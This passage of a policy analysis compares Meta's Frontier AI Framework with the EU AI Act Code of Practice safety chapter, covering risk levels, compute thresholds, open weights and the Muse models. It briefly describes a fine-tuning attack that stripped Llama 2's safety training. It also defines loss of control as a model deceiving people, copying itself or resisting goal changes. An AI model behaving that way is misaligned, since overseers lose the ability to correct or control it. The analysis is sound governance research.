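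| Moderate | The model does not help significantly | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Whether a model counts as critical also depends on how Meta plans to deploy it. If filters and monitoring work well enough, a model that Meta keeps on its own servers might never count as critical, while the same model with open weights would.

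If Meta trains a model that is unusually good at guiding people through laboratory work, the relevant outcome is CB 1. Its threat scenario is that small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex biological protocols.

Meta first tests an early version for the enabling capabilities, such as reproducing complete protocols and interpreting scientific images. If the model falls short on any of them, Meta continues training. If it is good enough at all of them, Meta investigates whether it would enable the scenario itself, perhaps with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group without it. If those with the model do much better but still cannot complete the work reliably, the model is rated high risk, and Meta can keep developing it but cannot release it. If they succeed consistently and the control group does not, the model appears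 to uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta pauses development.

Now suppose that a competitor released an equally capable model a month earlier. Small groups could use that model instead, so the scenario would no longer depend on Meta's model, which therefore wouldn't be rated critical. It might not be rated high either, because Meta's definition of an uplift study gives the control group access to "existing AI models", and people using Meta's model might do no better than that group. Meta could then rate the model moderate and release it, although the same abilities would have stopped its development before the competitor's release. Under the net-new test, an outcome also stops meeting the criteria once people can bring it about with existing tools, and Meta reserves the right to remove such outcomes.

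The idea behind this is reasonable, since withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison is only fair if the other model is as easy to misuse. A competitor may keep its model behind filters and monitoring, while Meta might publish the weights of its own. Meta does not say whether it would count a model restricted like that as an existing resource. If every developer reasoned this way, the first to release a dangerous model would give all the others a justification for releasing theirs.

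Without the competitor, the model stays on hold while Meta tries to reduce the risk to moderate. If that fails, Meta looks for other barriers to the catastrophe. For example, the group might still need to obtain a restricted pathogen, which the model can't help with. Meta then adds this step to the framework as a new threat scenario and reassesses the model, which can move from critical to high even though the model itself hasn't changed.

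This is odd on a literal reading, because a model needs to enable only "at least one" scenario to be critical, and this one still does. Meta reasons that each scenario covers one essential step, so blocking another essential step still prevents the catastrophe. The rule for high models still forbids release, which limits the loophole. But development would resume, the model would probably become more capable, and Meta alone would judge whether the other step was still blocked.

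### What Meta left open

Meta sets no numerical threshold for "significant uplift" or for the enabling capabilities. It says the science of evaluation is not robust enough, so experts deliberate and senior decision-makers approve the result. That reason is fair, but it leaves outsiders unable to check a rating against a published standard. xAI published quantitative thresholds in August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not specified how crossing them would lead to mitigation. Thresholds are of little use without consequences, which Meta did attach to its levels.

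Meta does not say who is on the leadership team that decides on releases. The team can ask for more testing, require more mitigation or approve the release. Meta does not list refusal as an option, although the rule for models rated high risk implies it. External experts take part in risk assessments "where appropriate" and in workshops "where relevant", so Meta could fully comply with the framework without consulting any. The Future of Life Institute also found no mention of internal or external audits.

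Meta's security commitment is worded most loosely for its most dangerous models. The framework promises to protect critical models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification that doesn't appear in the entry for high models. Read strictly, this allows Meta to forgo better protection for a critical model if it would cost too much, even though a thief would get a model that Meta had refused to release.

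Meta weighs benefits against risks for every model below the critical level, including those at the high level, which it has said it will not release. It admits that both benefits and risks are hard to quantify. Presumably the benefits are meant to influence how Meta develops a high-risk model and mitigates its risks, not whether Meta releases it, but the text doesn't make this clear. Meta can also add or remove outcomes as its understanding changes, and it names nobody who has to approve such a change.

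### Early reviews

Reviewers gave Meta credit for accepting any limits. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published three days after the framework, called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned for open-source AI. By December, eight of twelve developers, including Meta, had policies with conditions for halting development, according to METR. Amazon and xAI were among the four that did not. Meta's admission complicates the view that it refused the Code to protect open release, since it had already agreed that it would have to keep some models closed.

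The Center for AI Policy mainly criticized the word "uniquely" as ambiguous. It asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. The definition in the appendix suggests that it would not, which makes the threshold clearer but harder to reach. The Center also objected that a model must have all the enabling capabilities, so one that helped with a single important step could escape some mitigations. This is true of the critical level, but the high level is broader because it covers a model that significantly improves performance on key tasks.

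Other early readers argued that the high and critical levels hardly differ. People have already made biological weapons, for example, so a model can rarely make an attack possible for the first time. It can make one possible for less money or for less skilled people, which counts as a new outcome under Meta's net-new test. But by that standard, they argued, almost any significant help "uniquely enables" an attack at some particular budget, so every model at the high level belongs at the critical level.

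This objection is strongest against the cyber scenarios, several of which already include a cost "significantly less" than black-market services. It is weaker against the laboratory scenario, because improving a group's chances differs from enabling it to succeed consistently. Even there, Meta would have to decide how often counts as "consistently", and that choice could determine whether it stops development or only postpones a release.

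Formal grades for Meta's framework were mixed. The Future of Life Institute gave it a D+ in December, the same grade as in July. The institute noted that only Meta had thresholds based on outcomes, but found that the trigger for mitigation was too high and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped write. Meta scored highest for modelling how risks lead to harm (41%), but got only 15% for governance, below the median of 20%.

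These reviews are not fully independent, because SaferAI also analysed the frameworks for the Future of Life Institute's summer index. SaferAI's scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how well the commitment is designed, so Meta loses no points for setting the critical threshold very high. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5%.

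## What the Code's safety chapter would have added

Meta already had rules for testing its most capable models and withholding dangerous ones. The safety chapter would mostly have added duties involving people outside the company, with independent evaluators testing a model before release and a regulator receiving reports on it. But these duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and Meta had very few of those in July 2025.

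### Which Meta models the chapter would have covered

Researchers usually estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Llama 4 models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so for them the formula includes only the active parameters.

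| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (unreleased) | 288 billion | more than 30 trillion | at least 5.2 × 10^25 | 5.2 |

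Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the threshold, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives the same total. The Behemoth estimate is less certain, because Meta published the size of the data mixture only for Llama 4 as a whole. This uncertainty hardly matters, since a model with 288 billion active parameters passes 10^25 after about 5.8 trillion tokens.

Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models that Meta did release, are well below the threshold. The estimate for Scout can be checked against its training time, which Meta reports as 5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran at the speed Meta gave for Behemoth's training, 390 trillion operations per second, the total would be 7 × 10^24 operations. This is higher than the estimate in the table but still under the threshold.

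The totals for Scout and Maverick are low partly because Meta trained them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, in this case Behemoth. The Commission's guidelines let a developer leave the larger model's training out of the total. If Meta had to include it, both totals would be more than five times the threshold.

The guidelines make developers count the computation they use to generate non-public synthetic data, which arguably includes Behemoth's predictions. Each predicted token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 5.8 × 10^11 in total. Running Behemoth over all of Maverick's data would therefore take 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough on its own to cross the threshold. But Meta says it reused predictions from Behemoth's own training for most of the data, and ran Behemoth again only for additional material. By that account,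 Maverick stays below the threshold, because crossing it would take extra runs on about 13 trillion of its 22 trillion tokens. Scout would need extra runs on only about 10 trillion of its 40 trillion tokens, so its status is less certain if Meta trained it the same way.

Llama 3.1 405B was therefore probably the only model Meta had released by July 2025 that the law presumed to pose systemic risk. Because the model came out in 2024, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. The chapter would have mattered mainly for later models. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the chairs say they drafted it for only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warn that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute within a few years. Meta would be one of those 5 to 15 companies as long as it trained models that rival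 the best available.

### The ten commitments compared with Meta's framework

The Commission suggested that companies outside the Code compare their own measures with it. The table makes a rough comparison for Meta, using the chapter by Samwald and colleagues and version 1.1 of Meta's framework. A "partial" gap means the framework had some of what the commitment requires, and a "full" gap means it had nothing comparable.

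| Commitment | What a signatory must do | What Meta's 2025 framework had | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Write, follow and regularly review a state-of-the-art framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy | A public framework, with no review schedule | Partial |
| 2. Risk identification | Use a structured process and always include four specified risks | Threat scenarios for cyber, chemical and biological risks | Partial |
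| 3. Risk analysis | Test for each risk, model it and estimate it; use external evaluators; monitor after release | Threat modelling and testing, with outside experts "where appropriate" | Partial |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set measurable tiers with a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Three risk levels with rules for stopping, but no measurable tiers or margin | Partial |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Use safeguards that withstand attack and suit the form of release | Examples of safeguards | Partial |
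| 6. Security mitigations | State which attackers the security must stop, and meet that goal | Limits on access and general protection against theft | Partial |
| 7. Model Report | Justify each release to the AI Office and keep the report current | Public model cards and research papers | Full |
| 8. Responsibilities | Assign oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk | An unnamed leadership team that approves releases | Partial |
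| 9. Serious incidents | Track incidents and report them by fixed deadlines | Nothing | Full |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records for ten years and publish summaries where necessary | A public framework, with no period for keeping records | Partial |

Meta fell short somewhere on every commitment in the chapter, but it already met some individual measures. It had written scenarios for each of its risks and modelled how they could lead to harm. It had also promised to stop developing a model whose risk was critical. Stelling and colleagues gave that policy 50%, the joint highest score among twelve companies. They marked it down because the threshold compares a model with what people can already do, rather than measuring absolute harm.

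The smaller gaps are mostly about deadlines and regular reviews. Under Commitment 1, a signatory must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must check at least once a year after the release whether it has followed the framework, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. Meta promised only to update its framework as the technology and its understanding changed.

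The gap under Commitment 5 is odder. Meta describes how it tests whether safeguards hold up, for instance with jailbreak attempts, but only for models it is not considering for external release. It makes no equally clear promise for models it does release, which far more people can attack. It does say it tests models with the tools an attacker might add, so it may well have tested the safeguards too.

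Writing the required documents would have been fairly easy. In August 2025, METR (2025) released an example framework into the public domain. It is based mainly on the final chapter and follows an earlier version based on the third draft. METR warns that the example may not fully meet the Code. A signatory's main expense is the work that the documents describe.

### Loss of control and harmful manipulation

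Meta's framework left out two of the four risks that every signatory must assess, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also left out radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer must write scenarios, set measurable tiers, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and defend its conclusion to the AI Office.

In the chapter, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. Meta said that its testing should account for deception, which can make results unreliable, but as with automated AI research, it treated deception only as a complication in testing for other dangers. Meta closed this gap in April 2026 by making loss of control one of the three areas of its revised framework.

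Manipulation is not among those three areas. It may be an especially awkward risk for Meta, because Meta builds its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The chapter regulates models, not social networks, but a signatory must consider how people will foreseeably use a model in products and monitor it in the products it runs itself. An assessment of manipulation would therefore have extended to Meta's main business. Whether this influenced Meta's refusal is speculation, since Kaplan never mentioned manipulation.

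Other developers also left out manipulation. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind covered all four areas on their list, which included manipulation and automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that Anthropic considered highly persuasive models but decided that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Meta's omission differs from the Code but does little to distinguish Meta from companies that signed.

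### Deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based on the model's capabilities, for each of the four specified risks. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the signatory has to describe the next level of danger in advance. It must also forecast when it expects to reach that tier, and include a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model, the model improves later, or users get around the safeguards.

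Meta's three levels are not measurable in this way, but its lists of enabling capabilities come closer to the Code. One listed capability is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Meta could have turned this into a tier by naming a test and a pass mark.

Meta's view is that evaluation is too immature for definitive numbers. The chapter partly allows for this, since a developer may express its estimate of a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The risk tiers must still be measurable, though, and a company and the AI Office could easily disagree about what counts as measurable when the available tests are poor.

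The chapter would also have changed how Meta compares its models with other companies' models. Under Meta's framework, a competitor's release of an equally dangerous model could lower the risk rating of Meta's own. A tier based on capabilities would not change because of a competitor's release. The Code does reduce some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published, or have passed a full assessment and had its report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, including its parameters if it is another company's model. Llama 3.1 405B might have qualified as a reference for later Meta models, but a competitor's closed model would not have, because Meta would not know its parameters.

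Reviewers disagree about the extent of Meta's existing control indicators, which are standards for how strong safeguards must be at each risk level. The Future of Life Institute found none. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its standards on containing a model, because it limits who has access at each level, but only 10% for its standards on safeguards for deployed models, because "moderate" risk is such a vague target. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on setting an overall risk tolerance, but with only 22%, so the chapter went well beyond what any of them had published on that point.

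### Independent external evaluation

Meta already brought in outside experts when it thought this appropriate, but under the chapter, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. A specialist whom Meta pays to join its own red team (a group that simulates attacks on a model) might therefore not qualify.

A signatory can proceed without an external evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one, but it has to search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it finds none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is also a suitable length for most evaluations. Unless the signatory plans for this during training, the search and testing could delay a release by two months.

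Meta argued in its framework that publishing a model lets the wider community assess it independently. The Code partly supports this argument. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and publishing the weights can count as access. But Meta can't take back weights once they are published, so outside evaluation at that stage cannot replace testing before release.

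None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had promised not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators. Meta's best legal argument is also against this measure. A company with a principled objection and a company that wanted to avoid the work would both have refused it, so the missing promise does not help to distinguish between them.

### A report to the regulator

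AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Model Report to the model cards that developers already publish, which describe a model and its test results. But in a Model Report, the developer has to argue that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that argument would fail.

The developer must also give the AI Office the evidence, including every evaluation result that bears on the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the safeguards and their limits. It must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It may redact only what national security law requires.

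The report is due by the time of release. A developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Exceptions include a model that has not changed and one that a better model will replace within a month.

Meta would already have had much of the information for the report, because its risk assessments document safeguards and the risks that remain. The main change would have been to let a regulator compare Meta's reasoning with its evidence. A company might dislike that even if its safety work were excellent, because the report also contains technical secrets and future plans. EU law protects the confidentiality of what the AI Office receives, but a leak would still be possible.

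### A stated security goal

A signatory must say which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and "non-state external threats", which the chapter defines as groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The signatory must then meet that goal with specific protections, such as encrypting stored model weights, keeping a register of every copy and checking the backgrounds of staff who can access the weights.

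Beyond limiting access, Meta promised only general protection against hacking and theft, without saying what kinds of attackers it meant to stop. Stelling and colleagues scored its security measures at 10%, compared with 74% for Amazon, whose framework spends nearly three pages on them. Meta runs some of the world's largest online services, so its actual security is probably much better than its score suggests. A company may also have good reasons not to publish the details. Leaving out the goal is harder to excuse, since saying that a model should be safe from a well-funded criminal group gives an attacker almost no help.

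This commitment would have required less of Meta than of most of its competitors. It ends when a developer publishes the model's weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download. Meta would have had to guard the weights of an openly released model only during development.

### Named responsibilities

The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, all of which a company must fill. It can do so by having a board committee oversee risk management, executives such as the head of research own the risks, an executive who does not run research or products support and monitor the work, and a chief auditor or someone similar assure the board that the work is adequate.

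This separates the people who want to release a model from the people who check it. At Meta, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk before the unnamed leadership team decided, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell who monitored the process. Independent checks were rare at other companies too. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit in the review by Stelling and colleagues.

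A company of Meta's size already has a board, senior executives and auditors, so it could have assigned these roles quickly. Doing so would have been a small burden, but it would have made particular executives answerable for a bad release.

On risk culture, the Future of Life Institute found no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation in Meta's framework. Meta does have a whistleblowing policy, however. In its July 2026 index, the institute called the policy's quality scores reasonable but found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

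### Monitoring after release

Signatories must keep gathering information about a model while it is on the market, to check whether its risks are still acceptable. They can choose among methods such as user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), research partnerships and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. If they find something important, they must reassess the model and update its Model Report.

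Meta wrote that it needed to observe models in use to judge its safeguards and framework. Stelling and colleagues found its commitments on this more detailed than Google DeepMind's, but Meta did not say what it would look for or what finding would make it act. The gap is partly technical. Meta listed better ways of monitoring open models after release among its research topics, so it knew that its existing methods were limited.

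### Serious incidents

Suppose intruders copy the weights of an unreleased Meta model with systemic risk. The chapter treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, so Meta would have to submit a first report within five days of discovering the theft.

| Date | What the Code requires | What Meta's 2025 framework required |
|---|---|---|
| By 6 March | An initial report to the AI Office on what happened, the harm, the model involved and Meta's response | No report |
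| By 3 April, then at least every four weeks | An update with any new findings | No update |
| By 9 July, if Meta resolves the incident on 10 May | A final report, at most 60 days after the resolution, with an analysis of the root cause | No report |
| For at least five years | Keeping the records | No rule |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. For other kinds of harm, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

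Meta's framework had measures to prevent such a theft but no steps to follow after one. The nearest thing is the phrase "response protocols" in a list of example safeguards. Article 55 has required Meta to report incidents since 2 August 2025, even though it refused to sign the Code. Besides the deadlines, the Code adds rules on what reports must contain and a duty to look for incidents in sources such as news articles and research papers.

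Three months after that duty took effect, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public information on a system at Meta for reporting serious incidents. It found none for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI either, and companies can report to the AI Office in confidence, so this is weak evidence that Meta was avoiding the duty. In related work, Meta publishes regular reports on threats to its social networks, and it had joined an agreement among leading developers to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

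### How outside reviewers rated the framework

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's measures with summaries of eight companies' safety frameworks, though three of the companies had none. This is the most direct outside comparison of Meta's framework with the final Code, but it describes the differences without scoring them. Its summaries are also inexact. For example, the institute writes that Meta's leadership team can halt a release, but Meta does not list that option.

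SaferAI published its ratings on 17 July 2025, the day before Meta's refusal (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). It scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, from 0% for a practice the company does not mention to 100% for an exemplary one. Meta got 22%, behind Anthropic with 35% and OpenAI with 33%. Its total was almost the same in the December paper by Stelling and colleagues, which gave Meta 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analysing them and 20% for treating them. Only OpenAI scored higher for analysis, with 28%.

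The criteria behind these scores resemble some of the Code's provisions, but the scores do not measure compliance with it. The paper calculates that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%. Meta's 21% is therefore low, but not because Meta ignored an established industry standard.

Stelling and other co-authors had also published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* in spring 2025. They searched the documents of more than a dozen companies, including Meta, for passages that matched measures in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens any claim that the drafters invented the measures from nothing, but it does not show that any company complied, because a relevant passage can fall far short of the measure.

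All these reviews rely mainly on what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more than it says, or may break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share. A commitment missing from Meta's framework is therefore stronger evidence of what Meta was willing to promise in public than of what it did.

Meta had revised its framework by the time of the institute's July 2026 index, in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, and its overall grade rose from D to D+, which moved it from sixth place to fourth. The institute credited Meta with more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, which had already been its strengths, but still recommended measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework.

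## Meta's open and closed model releases as evidence

Several commitments in the Code's safety chapter are harder to keep for a model that anyone can download. In July 2025 Meta was the best-known American developer of such models, so it may have refused to sign the Code to protect its freedom to publish them.

Meta gave researchers the weights of the first Llama model in February 2023, and that July it released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the best closed models of the time. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an accompanying essay arguing that open source was the way forward for AI. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 kept open release as the company's general approach, subject to the framework's risk thresholds.

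A developer loses control of a model's weights once others have copied them. Meta could therefore have seen pressure to stop publishing weights in the Code's commitments to monitor a model, maintain its safeguards, secure its weights and withdraw it if necessary. Whether it would have been right depends on how the Act and the Code treat open models.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the Act's two documentation duties. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

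Recital 104 of the EU AI Act describes the exemptions for open-source models as exceptions to "transparency-related requirements". The idea is that people who can download and inspect a model already have much of what the documentation would tell them. They still learn little about the training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

The same reasoning explains why the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Being able to inspect a model does not make it less dangerous, and someone who wants to misuse it has the same access as everyone else. Under the recital, openness is therefore not enough to excuse such a model from the rules. Lawmakers kept the duties even though they foresaw that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. For this reason, Recital 112 says that early notification is especially important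 for models that a developer plans to release openly.

A company has the same exemption for smaller models, and loses it at the same point, whether or not it signs the Code. Meta therefore could not have preserved or widened the exemption by refusing to sign.

Meta probably could not have used the open-source exemption in Article 53(2) for Llama, because the Llama licence does not qualify as free and open-source. The Commission's guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including limits based on the number of users and a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Kazeeva, of the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, objects that the Act exempts free and open-source AI systems without defining them precisely, but that criticism concerns Article 2(12), a separate exemption for AI systems. Article 53(2) is somewhat clearer.

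Under the Llama licence, a company with more than 700 million monthly users when a version comes out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This affects only a handful of companies, but it is still a limit based on the number of users. The licence also prohibits certain uses for everyone. Some of those prohibitions might be acceptable, since the guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions.

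The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has long said that Llama is not open source. Three months before Meta's refusal, it wrote to Virkkunen about how mislabelling models as open source affects enforcement of the Act. The letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), describes the exemption as covering licences that allow anyone to use, study, modify and share a system.

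The exemption was therefore of little use to Meta in July 2025. Llama 3.1 405B was almost certainly too large for it, and the smaller Llama models had licences that did not qualify. Meta could have made the smaller models eligible at any time by choosing a standard licence.

### How the safety chapter treats published weights

The Code's security commitment ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, but Article 55 of the AI Act has no such cut-off. Although no sensible reading of Article 55 would require developers to protect published weights, a developer that hasn't signed the Code has to make that argument itself. On this point, an open developer would have been better off signing.

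Monitoring is harder for an open model but still possible. Many of the methods that the chapter suggests, such as searching code repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, work without access to users' conversations. Meta would still learn less about an open model than about a closed one, and it would have to allow for this when judging whether the risks remained acceptable.

Safeguards are a much more serious problem. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The drafters give the example of fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains a published model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

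The measure also directs developers to take account of how they release a model. This is more naturally read as requiring sturdier safeguards for open models, since more people can attack them and nobody can repair the copies, though Meta may have hoped it meant judging open models by what is feasible for them. Some of the chapter's suggested safeguards remain in place after the weights are published, such as removing hazardous material from the training data. The chapter also suggests staging access, for instance by not publishing the weights at first.

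If a signatory finds that a model's risk is unacceptable, it must act, and its options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall aims to have it returned or disabled. Because withdrawal is defined by its aim, the developer of an open model could argue that it had withdrawn the model by taking down its own downloads and asking other hosts to do the same, even though copies would survive.

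The greater burden comes before release, when a developer must be satisfied that a model's risks are acceptable and will stay so. It can count on correcting some mistakes in a closed model later, but with an open model it has to anticipate what people will do to it, including removing its safeguards. It also cannot expect those people to take over its duties, because under the guidelines someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation, and a fine-tuning attack takes a tiny fraction of that.

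The chapter burdens open models more than closed ones, so a developer that publishes its most capable models has a reason to dislike it. But this explains less of Meta's refusal than it seems to. Article 55 already requires Meta to mitigate the systemic risks of its models, open or closed. Under its own framework, Meta also rated models according to how it planned to release them and could not release any that remained at high risk. Mistral and OpenAI, which both publish the weights of some models, signed the Code.

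### The European limits in the Llama licences

Meta restricted its open models in Europe before a draft of the Code existed. When it released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, it did not license the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use the two small text-only models. Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, has the same exclusion, which covers the whole release because both released models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal.

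These limits are not evidence of what Meta thought of the Code. Meta had announced in July 2024 that it would hold multimodal models back from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty at the time was whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts.

Meta's model releases make it harder to believe that it refused the Code for the sake of European developers. On 18 July 2025, a start-up in Paris or Berlin had no licence to build on Meta's newest open models, and Meta's refusal did not change that. Meta may have been more concerned about open release elsewhere. It publishes the same weights worldwide, so any safeguard it added to satisfy the AI Office would also be in the version that Americans download. That worry is plausible, but it is quite different from Kaplan's complaint that the Code would hold back companies in Europe.

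The exclusion probably does not take Llama 4 outside the Act either. Under the guidelines, a developer can pass the provider's duties to whoever brings a model into the EU, but only if the developer has clearly ruled out distributing and using the model there, including inside other products. Meta's terms expressly let Europeans use products that contain the models, so a company in California can build Llama 4 into an app and offer it in Europe.

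### From Llama to Muse

Meta's next family of models, Muse, came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg created in mid-2025. Meta has published the weights of some of these models but not others.

| Release date | Model | Status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch; open since 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
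| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed; Meta still undecided in mid-October |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed; Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary |

The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls Muse Spark Meta's first model without open weights. This is true of Meta's main language models, but in 2023 the company withheld a speech generator, Voicebox, for fear of misuse. Zuckerberg wrote on the day Muse Spark launched that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

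Meta also had a safety reason to keep this model closed. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the "high risk" level before safeguards. Meta released it with several layers of safeguards, but a downloaded copy would lack any that run on Meta's servers.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the Act requires, gives 8 April 2026 as the date its closed model, Muse Spark, entered the EU market. The model launched the same day. Meta was thus willing to offer Europeans a new multimodal model as a service, a year after denying them a licence for Llama 4.

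In August Meta resumed publishing model weights. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that only five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, Meta promised to open it. The promise came with the release of Muse Glimmer and a long essay by Zuckerberg. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with Chinese ones.

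Meta kept the promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Meta gave this version additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and reported that the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, quotes the model card's advice to deploy the model inside a larger system with further guardrails. Meta cannot ensure that people who download the model follow this advice.

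Meta has been less forthcoming about its newest models. The Next Web reported in September that Meta had not decided whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3 (*Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta was still undecided on 12 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. That day, Meta introduced Muse Wonder through its paid developer service and its coding tool, without saying whether it would publish the weights (*Muse Wonder*, 2026).

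Meta launched Muse Wonder and opened the older Muse Spark 1.2 three days apart. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta does not generally open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. In autumn 2026, Meta was therefore publishing good models while keeping its best one closed.

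### The new models under the EU rules

Kitson links the release of Muse Spark Open to the Act's open-source exemption, but the model probably doesn't qualify. According to Lambert, its custom licence requires companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business to make a separate agreement with Meta. Developers must also display "Built with Muse" on their products and follow an acceptable use policy, and the terms extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. The revenue condition alone resembles the requirements for separate commercial licences that the Commission's guidelines rule out.

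The licence does not matter if the model has systemic risk. By the usual formula, a model with 42 billion active parameters passes the computing threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Muse Spark Open could well be over the threshold. Muse Glimmer is a better candidate for the exemption because it has a true open-source licence and is small, having been distilled from a larger model.

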